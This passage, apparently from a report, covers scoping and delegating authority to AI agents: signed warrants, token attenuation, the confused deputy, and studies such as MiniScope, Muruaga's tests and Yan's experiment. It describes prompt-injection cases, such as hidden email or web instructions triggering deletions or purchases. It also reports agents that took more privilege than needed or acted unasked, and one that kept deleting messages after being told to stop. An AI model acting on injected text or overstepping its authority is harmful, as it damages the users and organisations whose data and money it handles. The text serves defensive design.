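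Private agency law would probably treat the generator company better. Suppose a manufacturer employs a purchasing director, lets him negotiate with suppliers and privately tells him not to sign for more than $5 million. He signs for $6 million. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, the manufacturer has to honour the contract if the supplier reasonably believed that the director had authority to sign it and based that belief on something the manufacturer had done, such as giving him the job. The manufacturer can then take up the breach of its instructions with him.

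The supplier cannot rely on apparent authority if it knew about the ceiling, or if the order was so unusual that a sensible business would have asked questions. The director's own assurance is not enough either, because an agent cannot create authority just by claiming to have it.

Private law also differs from government contracting law after an agent has been dismissed. A manufacturer's former director can keep apparent authority until the supplier has reason to know that he has gone, so the manufacturer has to tell the people he dealt with. The supplier has no such protection when a contracting officer loses a warrant on Tuesday and signs a contract on Wednesday.

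Ratification is also easier, because a manufacturer that keeps the generators after learning what happened will usually have ratified the purchase by its conduct, without any committee or legal opinion. If the manufacturer does not owe the money, the supplier may be able to recover its loss from the director personally, since someone who signs on another's behalf normally gives an implied promise that he has the authority to do so. The supplier can recover only as much of the $6 million as the director is able to pay.

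### Who should bear the loss

The government's rule gives suppliers a strong reason to check an officer's authority, and it protects taxpayers from officials who are careless or corrupt. The private rule gives companies a reason to supervise their agents and announce the limits of the agents' authority. It also saves suppliers from investigating every signature, which would make ordinary trade slow and expensive.

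A sensible way to choose between these rules is to ask who could have caught the mistake more easily. The generator company could have discovered a $5 million ceiling by asking to see a one-page certificate, so there is a reasonable case for making it bear at least some of the loss. The Merrills would have had to find a regulatory exception that the insurer's own agents had apparently overlooked. The insurer could have prevented that mistake far more easily by training its agents, yet the law put the loss on the farmers.

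The recent rewrite of the FAR makes the government's position harder to defend. Crowell & Moring's comparison shows that the old FAR required information on the limits of contracting officers' authority to be "readily available to the public". The new text drops this sentence. Agencies may still publish the limits, and a supplier can still ask for the certificate, but the supplier still bears the risk of not knowing the limits.

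The omission is odd because the same rules still require openness about the contracting officer's representative, a less powerful official who helps to monitor a contract but cannot change its price, quantity or delivery terms. The officer must send the contractor a copy of the representative's designation, which specifies the extent and duration of the representative's authority. The designation must also warn that the representative may be personally liable for unauthorised acts. The overhaul's stated aim is speed. Kevin Rhodes, procurement chief at the White House budget office, said in its announcement (OMB, 2026) that agencies should not be measured by "how well people navigate paperwork". But a published list of officers and their ceilings would save suppliers time as well as protect them.

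An organisation that lets an AI agent place orders has the same choice about its suppliers, whatever the law later decides about liability for the agent's acts. If a supplier's computer can check the agent's spending limit in a second before accepting an order, it seems fair for a supplier that skips the check to bear the loss. That is much less fair when the limit is in an internal policy the supplier cannot see.

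## Scope: what an agent's warrant must say

The *scope* of an agent's warrant is the set of actions the warrant permits and the limits on them. A spending limit is easy for a supplier's computer to check because it is a single number, but most of the limits a company wants to put on an agent take more explaining. An agent that looks after databases might have permission to clear out old records, but someone still has to decide which records, how many and at what time of night. Custom settled these details for a ship's carpenter, but an agent's warrant has to state them.

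Companies often avoid this work by giving an agent a role or an account. A database administrator's account can typically read, change or delete anything in the databases at any hour, whatever the task. Coetzee (2026), in *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, objects that an agent with such an account always has the role's full authority, even when a poisoned document has misled it. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, similarly objects that business agents typically receive every tool their role might need at setup.

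Giving the agent fewer tools helps only a little. *Capability gates* control which tools an agent can use. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of software frameworks for building agents, found that the frameworks had these gates but did not, by default, check whether each call was authorised. An agent given a deletion tool to use on one table could try it on any other.

A scope therefore needs to limit the action (such as deleting rows), the object it affects (such as one table), and the argument values, which are the settings sent with a request (such as the minimum age of the rows). It also needs a cap on what all the requests together may do or spend, an expiry date, permitted hours, and any circumstances that must hold when the agent acts, such as a spare copy of the database being in working order. Some acts need fresh approval from a person every time. *Authorization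 Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) also proposes limiting how much data a tool returns to the model. For example, an agent investigating a slow search needs to know how long the search took, but not the customer's address.

### A warrant for a database agent

Suppose an online bookseller wants an agent to do overnight maintenance on its production databases, the live ones its shop depends on. The agent's warrant might read as follows.

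| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Issuer | J. Whitcombe, director of infrastructure, signing through the company's authorisation server |
| Holder | Database maintenance agent, release 4.2, identified by its own signing key |
| Accountable person | R. Lindqvist, database operations manager |
| Purpose | Keep the orders and customers databases fast and available |
| Valid | 21:00 on 14 October 2026 to 05:00 on 15 October 2026 |
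| Read performance data | Orders and customers databases; at most 1,000 rows per call, with personal details masked |
| Rebuild an index | Same databases; tables up to 200 GB; between 01:00 and 04:00 only; at most six in total |
| Delete rows | Session log table only; rows at least 90 days old; at most 50,000 per call and 500,000 in total |
| Add storage | At most 100 GB per call and 300 GB in total |
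| Restart a database copy | Spare copies only; only while monitoring shows another spare working; at most twice |
| Fresh approval | Lindqvist or the on-call engineer must approve the exact command before the agent restores a backup or changes a table's structure |
| Forbidden | Deleting a table or backup; reading payment data; changing access rights; switching off the audit log |
| Total budget | £400 in cloud charges, including charges run up by any helper |
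| Onward delegation | One level; a helper gets equal or narrower authority, shares all the totals above and may not delegate |
| Suspension | Automatic after five refused requests in ten minutes, if the audit log stops recording, or if the model inside the agent changes; Lindqvist or the on-call engineer may also suspend at any time |
| Anything else | Refused |

The enforcement point cannot check all of this from the request alone. It also needs a clock, a running count of deleted rows and a current reading directly from the monitoring system. The agent cannot supply that reading, because if it were mistaken about the state of the spare copies, it would repeat the mistake in its request. The purpose is written for people, since no simple check can determine whether an action serves it.

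Eight hours is long compared with the token lifetimes in current proposals. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza 2026), a draft on agents' tokens, recommends that the first token last as long as the whole job and no longer, and that a token for a single call last about as long as the call. Coetzee's draft goes further and ties each working token to one declared action, with a lifetime of seconds. An eight-hour warrant is compatible with both, because it can set the outer limits for the night while a short-lived token authorises each command within them. Both drafts are individual submissions to the body that standardises internet protocols, and neither is an adopted standard.

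### Three requests

At 22:40 the agent asks to delete 40,000 rows from the session log, all at least 120 days old. It has already deleted 310,000 rows that evening. The enforcement point verifies the issuer's signature, the holder's key and the time. The warrant covers the tool, table, age and number of rows, and the new total would be 350,000, which is under the limit, so the enforcement point allows the deletion.

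At 23:15 the agent sends a similar request with one extra setting, "cascade", which makes the database also delete any records linked to those rows, including customers' order histories. The table, age and row count are within their limits, but the warrant contains nothing about cascading, so the enforcement point refuses the request.

At 01:30 the agent asks to rebuild the index on a 150 GB table of orders. Whitcombe allowed this between 01:00 and 04:00 because the shop is normally quiet then. Tonight a long-awaited novel went on sale at midnight, and customers are ordering at ten times the usual rate. A rebuild will slow the shop badly, contrary to the warrant's purpose, but the enforcement point allows it because the request satisfies every written limit.

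Whitcombe could fix the third case by permitting rebuilds only when orders fall below 50 a minute, and probably would after that night, but the fix depends on someone having thought of the problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, describes this as a recurring weakness of access controls, which check whether a type of action is permitted, not whether anyone intended this particular action now. Coetzee concedes that the SPT-Txn design does not protect against an agent that has authority to do something harmful "and does exactly that".

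### Unlisted arguments

The refusal at 23:15 was reasonable even though Whitcombe never prohibited cascading. Whitcombe may not have known that the setting existed, and the supplier of the database tool may have added it last week. If an enforcement point allows any argument the warrant doesn't mention, every new feature of a tool widens every warrant that covers the tool, without any decision by the issuer. Refusing by default means that a harmless new setting will make a call fail until someone amends the warrant, but that is usually less trouble than restoring customers' order histories.

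Under Niyikiza's draft, once a token limits any argument of a tool, the enforcement point must reject every argument that the token does not name. It must also reject a call that leaves out a limited argument. Otherwise, an agent could omit the minimum age from a deletion, and the tool might fall back on its own default and delete rows of any age. An issuer who wants to leave an argument unrestricted must name it and mark it as open to any value.

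The draft defines a small set of conditions for limiting a call's arguments. The issuer can require an argument to equal a given value, fall within a range, or belong to a list, and can combine these conditions. An enforcement point that does not recognise a type of condition must refuse the call, because skipping the condition would remove a limit the issuer meant to impose.

If a token lists a tool without limiting its arguments, the agent may call that tool with any arguments. An issuer who lists "delete rows" and forgets to specify a table has authorised the agent to delete any rows the tool can reach. Software for writing warrants ought to require explicit confirmation before it issues an entry like that.

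### Harm that adds up

Limits on single calls do little to restrain an agent that makes many calls. If its only limit were 50,000 rows per call, an agent making one call a second could delete 180 million rows in an hour without breaking a rule. The Air Force's money ceilings for contracting officers have a similar gap, but a person can sign only a limited number of contracts in a day.

Niyikiza's tokens restrict which calls an agent may make but not their number or order, and the draft leaves rate limits and monitoring to other systems. The totals in the bookseller's warrant therefore work only if the enforcement point keeps count. *CreepScope* (2026), a study of the authority that agents keep after using it, likewise distinguishes authorising each call from minimising an agent's privileges over its whole period of work.

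Keeping count is harder when several programs share a limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent with authority to buy one item that asks two purchasing agents to buy one each. Both obey their own limits, but the company ends up with two items. To prevent this, the system has to check what remains of the shared limit and reserve part of it in a single step, so that two agents cannot both claim the last item. The count also becomes uncertain if the bookseller's agent loses contact with the database halfway through a deletion. Nobody knows at first whether the rows are gone, so the safe course is to count them as deleted until the database confirms otherwise.

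Some harm comes from a combination of actions, even when the agent does none of them too often. An agent may have good reason to read customers' addresses and to email outsiders, but an agent that can do both can leak the addresses. Noyan therefore proposes rules against particular combinations. An enforcement point can apply such a rule only if it has a record of the agent's earlier actions.

### Who writes the scope

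Someone had to choose each of the more than a dozen numbers in the bookseller's warrant. People who know the databases are the obvious choice to write it, but in *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) argue that writing a correct policy takes security expertise, and that a policy fixed in advance often does not fit what an agent turns out to need.

In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) try to move decisions about what an agent may do from prompts and program settings into a document that the people responsible can review. Their Agentic Delegation Policy has six parts: purpose, authority, information and memory, coordination, assurance, and evolution (what happens when the model or tools change). It sorts actions into those the agent may take alone, those it may propose for a person to approve, and those it may never take. In their example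 of a hospital discharge system, the software may read a patient's chart, compare lists of medicines, and draft discharge instructions for a clinician, but it may never sign a discharge order. The policy also sets conditions for stopping, such as a gap in the chart that is still unresolved after two hours.

The main advantage of such a policy is that a clinician could read and correct it, but it is not yet a set of checkable rules. Arora and colleagues believe that existing software can encode some parts, including lists of permitted tools and triggers for approval, but that expressing purpose needs a richer notation that nobody has developed. They wrote the policy with advice from two experienced practitioners and have not yet tested it on a working system.

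An AI model could write the rules instead. It can read each task and propose a separate set of permissions for it in seconds. But whatever misleads the agent could also mislead the model that writes its warrant. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a partial defence for coding agents. Before a model receives any text from the project's files or tools, it predicts which permissions the task will need. Ordinary software then validates the prediction and turns it into an upper limit on the agent's permissions for the whole task. A malicious instruction hidden in a file arrives too late to raise that limit. But the model also has to make its prediction when it has the least information about the work, so it may propose too few permissions or, to be safe, too many.

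CAPMAS, a system by Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, also selects permissions flexibly but checks them strictly. According to Zhou and Zhang, it selects permissions by comparing their meaning with that of the task, then puts them in tokens that later holders can narrow but not widen. The cryptography prevents anyone from adding to the permissions first selected, but it can't correct a selection that was too broad. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt can lead to a request for broader permissions than the user intended.

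### Permissions requested during a session

Researchers at Berkeley and IBM built MiniScope for assistants that use people's email, calendars and files. It starts an agent with no permissions and adds them as the work requires. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it wants to make. MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions that would cover the plan and asks the user for any they haven't already granted. The user can allow each permission once, for the session or always, or refuse it. MiniScope then checks every call and keeps the user's passwords and other credentials away from the agent.

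The calculation uses the permissions that services such as Gmail already define for outside apps. Each permission covers a group of operations, and one permission is broader than another if it covers all the same operations and more. Finding the right set can be hard, because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations are available through more than one route. MiniScope weights each permission by the number of operations it allows, then picks the set with the lowest total weight that covers every planned call. Suppose two narrow permissions cover two and four operations, a broad one covers fifteen, and either choice would satisfy the plan. MiniScope picks the two narrow ones, because their total weight is six rather than fifteen.

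Zhu and colleagues show how this could stop an attack. A user asks an agent to reply to an email about an event, and the agent gets permission to read the user's mail. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope prompts the user to grant full access, and the user, who never wanted to delete anything, refuses. The defence works only if the user notices. MiniScope also does not distinguish between uses of the same permission, so once the agent has permission to send mail, it does not prevent an attacker from changing the recipient. The bookseller's limits on tables and row counts would need a separate mechanism.

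Choosing the "smallest" set of permissions also requires a judgement. Counting operations treats permission to delete a file as no worse than permission to read one, although a developer can substitute a different measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether a task has only one best set. An agent might do a job with either read access to every calendar or write access to one. Neither permission includes the other, so someone has to decide which is less risky.

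Zhou and Zhang find a related problem one step earlier, in the choice of plan. An assistant could prepare a report from approved records on the company's own computers, or it could pull a larger set of data and send it to an outside analysis service. Even permissions calculated exactly for the second plan would give the agent more access than the job requires. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the system first look for an adequate plan within the permissions already granted and propose an extension only if it finds none.

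A good policy can also lose its limits when it is translated into technical controls. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The written policy records this correctly, but the credential made from it carries only a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential properly and would still deliver anything to anyone. Their test for a faithful translation is that the policy must permit every effect the technical controls allow. For the bookseller, this means checking that the database tool receives the limit on tables, or that the enforcement point applies the limit before the request reaches the tool.

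### How often agents exceed the task

Agents often take more authority than they need when they have the choice. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, report a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a lower-privilege tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases. The choice may be less clear-cut in real work. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that ToolPrivBench, a test of this kind, discards cases in which human reviewers find the difference in privilege ambiguous.

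Rashidi's review describes another experiment, which measured how often coding agents took harmless but unrequested actions. It included about 7,500 runs across four products, six underlying models and 500 scenarios. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Code was 0.0% when the prompt stated what the agent had authority to do, and rose to 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. This is a good reason to show an agent its warrant, even though the enforcement point would apply it anyway. But a written instruction is not enough by itself. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox and continued when she told it to stop.

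Models have also had trouble choosing the narrowest permissions. Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope's calculation with models' own choices on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. Proprietary models scored 70–83% for optimality and open-source models 20–34%. The comparison favours MiniScope because its own measure defines the optimum. Models have also improved since 2025. The same calculation showed that six real connections between assistants and applications had more permissions than they needed. MiniScope's checks added at most 7% to running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked the user for confirmation 18–60% of the time, depending on the type of user.

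Yan's experiment is the most direct test of whether ordinary people can set the limits. In August 2026, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or refused each action. A second decided only the cases a model passed to them. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

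People who wrote rules blocked only about 40% of the excess actions, compared with 60% for people who decided everything and 54% for those who had a model's help. The difference between the rule writers and the people with a model's help was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The main reason for the rule writers' lower rate was that they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the actions they were asked about. Their "never" rules automatically blocked 31 excess actions, but they wrote only 16 such rules. In the group with a model's help, the model flagged all seven excess actions, but people still approved 46% of them.

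This protection blocked few necessary actions. Participants who made every decision themselves let through 94% of them, those with a model's help let through 97%, and Yan reports that the rate stayed high among those who wrote rules. The results do not measure harm, though. For example, nearly everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would probably welcome. Nothing real was at stake, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later than the rest. The finding that people avoid firm rules is still a good reason for a company to have someone like Lindqvist set them, rather than whoever is using the agent.

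Turning even a simple rule into a technical check introduces errors. Yan had a model label tools by their consequences, based on their names and descriptions, and then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user cut the share they missed to 11% but caused more needless interruptions. Yan concludes that such a model is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. A company with a few dozen database tools could have a person check every label, but this is impractical for an assistant that discovers new tools as it works.

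### Would a narrow scope make the agent useless?

People use agents because they cannot predict every step of a job. Arora and colleagues make this unpredictability a condition for using an agent, and they recommend something simpler for an automated code reviewer, whose work is largely predictable. But a detailed warrant seems to require predicting those steps. If the bookseller's agent finds that a failing disk is slowing the shop, and its warrant covers only indexes, logs, storage and restarts, it has to wake an engineer. An engineer who is woken often enough may give the agent an administrator's account. Zhu and colleagues report that users who set up their own agents often grant too much access for convenience.

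A warrant limits effects and need not prescribe steps. The bookseller's agent can investigate in any order, try several remedies and change its mind, as long as it does not touch payment data or delete more than 500,000 rows. An issuer may know which outcomes would be unacceptable even if they cannot foresee how the agent will solve a problem.

The scope can also grow during the job. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first, because diagnosing a problem often takes less access than fixing it. The agent could read the disk's error reports under its existing warrant, then ask for permission to move the data to one named replacement disk. The engineer would still have to wake up, but would have a precise question to answer. They also suggest letting one approval cover all the calls that carry out the same decision, which would reduce the number of prompts and the risk that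 people stop reading them.

Noyan's design avoids some of the waiting. It sets a ceiling for each role, uses a classifier to select what the current task needs, and always prohibits dangerous combinations. If the classifier grants too much, the agent still cannot exceed the ceiling. This division of work seems the most sensible, since people write the firm limits once, with time to think, and software handles the variation between tasks. For the bookseller, the ceiling could include permission to move data between disks, which the agent would receive only on nights when a disk was failing.

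It is still uncertain how much useful work narrow scopes prevent. Zhu and colleagues argue that MiniScope doesn't affect ordinary tasks because the calls those tasks make stay within the granted permissions, but this assumes that the user grants everything the task needs. Surapani and colleagues say the field has no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and want researchers to measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. A company can collect some of this evidence itself. For example, Lindqvist could review the refused requests each week and look for ones that should have been allowed, to find where the warrant is too narrow.

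## Passing authority to another agent

The bookseller's database agent has enough authority for a night's maintenance, but few of its jobs need all of that authority. It could have a helper clean up old log entries while it investigates a slow search. Agents often divide work this way because helpers can specialise and work at the same time. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes coding assistants in which one agent plans a change, another extracts the requirements and a third writes and tests the code.

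The easiest way for an agent to give a helper access is to share a copy of its own credential, but the helper could then do everything the agent can. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* (Bucci, Caballero and colleagues), a working draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, compares this to telling a friend your personal entry code for a nightclub. The club can't tell which of you came in, and you can't shut your friend out without changing your own code. The report calls this impersonation and reserves "delegation" for arrangements in which you can withdraw your friend's access separately and the records show who used it.

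### The confused deputy

Even an honest helper is dangerous if it has too much authority, because other people can exploit that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler, unlike the customers, had permission to write to the company's billing file. As the lecture slides *Confused Deputy* explain, a customer could name the billing file for this output. The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write there, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

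A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The compiler had some permissions from the customer and others from the company, and nothing in the customer's request determined which it should use.

AI agents are easy to confuse in this way because any text they read may affect what they do. In the March 2026 version of the draft on agents' tokens, Niyikiza gives the example of a token that lets an agent check whether a flight has seats but also lets it buy a ticket on a company card. Instructions hidden in a web page could lead the agent to buy a ticket.

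Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable token that names an object and permits its holder to do something with that object. With capabilities, a Tymshare customer would have given the compiler a token for the debugging file. No customer could have supplied a token for the billing file, and the compiler would have used its own token for that file only when recording charges.

This protection is weaker if one token covers several objects, because the request must then name the object separately. The bookseller's warrant allows index rebuilds in both the orders and customers databases, so a helper working on orders should get a token only for the orders database.

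### From capabilities to signed tokens

In 1966, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described tokens called capabilities for programs that shared one computer. The operating system could keep these tokens out of users' reach, but tokens that travel between computers need cryptography to prevent forgery.

Macaroons, introduced in 2014 by researchers at Google and elsewhere, are tokens that use a chain of codes. The issuer computes the first code from the token's contents and a secret key. A holder can add a restriction, such as "only before midnight", by using the current code as the key to compute a new one, then passing on the token with only the new code. The recipient can't recover the old code, so it can't remove the restriction. One drawback is that a service needs the issuer's secret key to check a macaroon. Asor (2026) points out in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*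 that every checker therefore holds the key that makes new tokens.

Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs a token with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to make tokens. Biscuit expresses a token's limits in a logic language that the checking service has to run.

Niyikiza's draft also uses public-key signatures, but with simpler kinds of limit, so that software can compare two tokens directly. Niyikiza's company, Tenuo, calls its tokens warrants, although the draft does not use that name. The draft is still one person's proposal, and its latest revision, dated 15 June 2026, expires on 17 December. Asor's competing draft, from September, takes a similar approach and is meant to converge with Niyikiza's. Another competitor, *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues,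 2026), proposes recording the chain of delegations inside a widely used type of access token.

### A valid token and an invalid one

For any token T, let C(T) be the set of calls it permits, where a call consists of a tool and the values of its arguments. The rule for passing on authority, known as attenuation, is:

C(child) ⊆ C(parent)

In words, the new token may permit only calls that the old token already permits. Because this rule applies at every step, the last token in a chain can never permit a call that the first does not.

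Suppose the database agent hands the log clean-up to a helper at 23:30. The table shows the relevant part of the agent's token, a valid helper token, and a helper token that breaks the rule.

| Term | Agent's token | Valid helper's token | Invalid helper's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Delete rows, among others | Delete rows | Delete rows |
| Table | Session log | Session log | Session log |
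| Age of rows | At least 90 days | At least 120 days | At least 60 days |
| Rows per call | At most 50,000 | At most 10,000 | At most 5,000 |
| Expires | 05:00 | 00:30 | 00:15 |

The first helper's token is valid because any row at least 120 days old is also at least 90 days old, and a call that deletes at most 10,000 rows also deletes at most 50,000. Leaving out the agent's other tools is another acceptable way to narrow the token.

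The invalid token allows only smaller batches and expires sooner, but these stricter limits cannot make up for letting the helper delete rows that are 70 days old, which the agent itself may not do. The agent can still sign such a token because it can make one without a server's help. The enforcement point finds the fault when the helper tries to use the token, and refuses every request that relies on it, even a request to delete rows that are 200 days old.

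The table omits the night's limit of 500,000 rows because the draft's tokens do not keep totals. The agent has already deleted 350,000 rows, so it and its helper can delete 150,000 more between them.

### The six checks

The enforcement point first verifies that the company's authorisation server signed the agent's token. It then makes six checks before it allows the helper's request:

1. The agent signed the helper's token, using the key that its own token names.
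2. The helper's token is exactly one step further down the chain than the agent's and does not exceed the maximum depth. The bookseller's warrant allows one step, so the helper cannot delegate.
3. The helper's token has not expired, and it expires no later than the agent's.
4. The helper's token permits only tools that the agent's token permits, with limits at least as strict.
5. The helper's token contains a digital fingerprint of the agent's token, which links it to that token and no other.
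6. The helper has signed the request with its own secret key, which proves that it is the rightful holder.

The fourth check is the most original part of the draft. If the agent's token limits any of a tool's arguments, the helper's token must list exactly the same arguments. If the helper's token omitted the minimum age, it would permit calls that leave the age out. A helper's token with an extra entry for cascading deletion would fail the check even if that entry required the setting to be off, because the agent's own token doesn't permit any call that includes the cascading argument.

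The comparison also rejects some harmless tokens. A limit of "either 5,000 or 10,000 rows" is narrower than "at most 50,000", but the draft has no rule for comparing a list with a range, so the enforcement point must reject the token. Niyikiza reports that an automated search found no errors in the comparison rules for cases with up to eight constraints and eight values. Fuller verification was still in progress in June.

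The fingerprint in the fifth check matters when an agent has several warrants. Suppose the database agent also had a warrant to delete log entries at customers' request. Without the fingerprint, the helper could present its token as if it came from that warrant. The helper still could not delete anything extra, but the records would link its deletions to the wrong job, and the wrong person's approval might appear to cover them.

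Proof of possession makes a stolen token useless to a thief who lacks the key. The helper signs the tool's name and the exact arguments, and the signature is valid only within about half a minute of the stated time. For an act that is hard to undo, such as a deletion, the enforcement point must also record each request it accepts so that nobody can resend it.

All this depends on the key staying secret, and Bucci and colleagues doubt that an AI agent can keep a secret from someone who asks for it cleverly enough. One proposal in their draft is to give the agent no secrets and have ordinary software sign for it. This seems wise for any agent that reads text from strangers.

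Making a narrower token does not cancel the broader one. Neil Madden pointed this out on a standards mailing list in June, noting that the recipient of a macaroon, by contrast, cannot recover the earlier, broader version. Niyikiza, signing as Niki (2026), answered that the agent needs to keep its own authority while delegating to several helpers, and that a helper with a copy of the agent's token still lacks the agent's key. The remaining risk is that someone who steals both the token and the key can use the token's full authority until it expires or the company withdraws it.

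A limit on further delegation can also backfire. Bucci and colleagues argue that a holder who may not delegate can simply share its secret or relay another program's requests as its own, and the records then no longer show who acted. Niyikiza likewise warns that setting the depth limit too low encourages agents to reuse broad tokens. But every extra step adds an agent whose choices the company has to trust, and Asor recommends a low limit, such as five. The bookseller's limit of one is reasonable for clearing a log, which a single program can finish, but would be too low for a job whose helpers need helpers of their own.

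### Harmful combinations

The six checks compare a token with its parent, but not with other tokens the same agent may hold. Suppose the bookseller's customer service department gives a helper a token to read customer records, and its marketing department gives the same helper a token to send email. Both tokens can pass every check, yet together they allow the kind of leak that Noyan's rules against certain combinations would prevent.

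Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, tackles this with a record of everything the agents have done during a session. Each agent's scope includes the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the pairs of actions that it may not combine (X). The system works out a helper's scope by merging the delegating agent's scope with the one set for the helper's role:

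S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The helper gets only the permissions in both scopes but is subject to the prohibitions in either. If reading confidential data and sending outside messages are a prohibited pair, the enforcement point blocks outside messages once the session's record shows that an agent has read the data. It can also block longer sequences, such as reading a file, copying it into a new one and sending the copy to a colleague.

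Muruaga tested the enforcement separately from the model's judgement. In AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, Muruaga inserted the attacker's chosen call straight after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker already controlled the model. The defence reduced the success rate of attempts to send out data or money from 75–100%, depending on the type of task, to zero. It also blocked all 544 attempted data thefts in another public test, InjecAgent.

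The result depends on a complete list of prohibited combinations. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list for InjecAgent, 39.9% of the data thefts succeeded. The system was also much weaker against attacks that need only one permitted action, 60.4% of which still succeeded in InjecAgent. An attacker can also bypass the record by reading the data in one session and sending it in the next.

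Across 949 pairings of a user's task with an attack, the protection reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed by 8.6 percentage points when simulated people could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused all such actions. Progent, an earlier system with hand-written rules for each tool, also stopped every attack in a matched comparison, with a similar drop in completed tasks. So a company may not need a record of combinations to stop the attacks in these tests, but it would need one to stop thefts in which each call looks acceptable on its own.

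Action types are also a crude guide to harm. Emailing a customer about her own order and emailing the whole customer list to a stranger both count as "sending outside". *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes granting authority over effects instead. Before a call runs, the service that will carry it out supplies a certified list of every effect the call could have, including those on third parties. For an email to Bob, the list would include disclosing the sender's data to Bob. This would let the bookseller permit the email about the order and forbid the one containing the customer list, but only if mail services and database suppliers describe their calls accurately.

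Someone also has to decide whose permission a combined action needs. *SARC* (2026) distinguishes between actions that need authority from every person or organisation concerned and actions that need it from any one of them, and warns against treating "any one" as the default. The bookseller could require both departments' authority for any email that contains customer records, so marketing's general permission to send mail would no longer be enough.

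### Keys and people

A valid chain of signatures proves which keys passed on authority, but a key alone does not identify a person who could answer for the result. Niyikiza leaves each organisation to connect keys to people. The draft also omits the usual field for naming the person a token represents, because a delegating agent could write any name there. The bookseller therefore needs its own register to connect the database agent's key to Lindqvist, whom the warrant names as accountable.

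None of the six checks restricts who receives authority. The database agent could name any public key as the helper's, including one that belongs to a program outside the company. That program would then hold the new token, though the token would be no broader than the agent's. To restrict who can be a helper, a company has to add a check against a list of approved keys.

Bucci and colleagues think a delegation chain is mainly useful for tracing blame backwards. If Alice delegates a permission to Bob, Bob to Carol and Carol to Dave, and Dave misuses it, Alice can hold Bob responsible without knowing Dave. Bob can then hold Carol responsible, and Carol can hold Dave responsible. This doesn't work when Carol and Dave are programs that exist for a few seconds, because neither can bear blame.

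### Checking with a central service

Ibrahim and Li prefer to keep authority out of tokens because a token's contents are fixed once it is issued, while agents' circumstances keep changing. In their design, a central service stores current relationships, such as "Bob may view this folder" and "Bob has delegated to this agent for an hour", and checks them at every request. An agent may open the folder only if it has an active session in the right part of the organisation and a chain of valid delegations connects it to someone who currently has access. If Bob loses access to the folder, so does every agent that relied on him.

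The service was fast in their tests. They generated artificial records for document-sharing and workplace-chat systems, then added agents and mixed permission checks with constant updates. Even with about 786,000 stored relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. But some checks were much slower. In the largest document test, adding agents raised the median time by 30% but more than doubled the average. They ran the tests on one computer, so the times exclude the network delay that a remote service would add to each request.

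A token check needs no call to a central server, but the enforcement point has to verify a signature for every token in the chain. Bucci and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation for long chains. For services that handle many thousands of requests a second, they suggest simpler tokens that a server can look up in a table. When an agent spends several seconds choosing its next action, a few milliseconds of checking will rarely affect which design is better.

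Tokens cope better with outages than a central service does, at least for reading. If the central service fails, agents either stop or work unchecked, whereas an enforcement point that has the issuer's public key can keep verifying tokens. But the draft requires enforcement points to keep a record of past requests for acts that are hard to undo, and the bookseller's nightly totals also need a shared count. If several enforcement points handle deletions, they have to stay connected, which removes much of the benefit of working offline.

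The central service gives a company more control. A change takes effect at the next request, and staff can check which agents currently have access to a customer's records. With tokens, the issuer may not know that a helper exists. However, everyone must trust the central service, and anyone who can alter its stored relationships can grant authority. Ibrahim and Li also concentrate on which resources an agent may reach, so limits like 50,000 rows per call would need extra conditions. Their design does not prevent harmful combinations either, since it checks whether an agent may open a file now, regardless of what the agent has already read.

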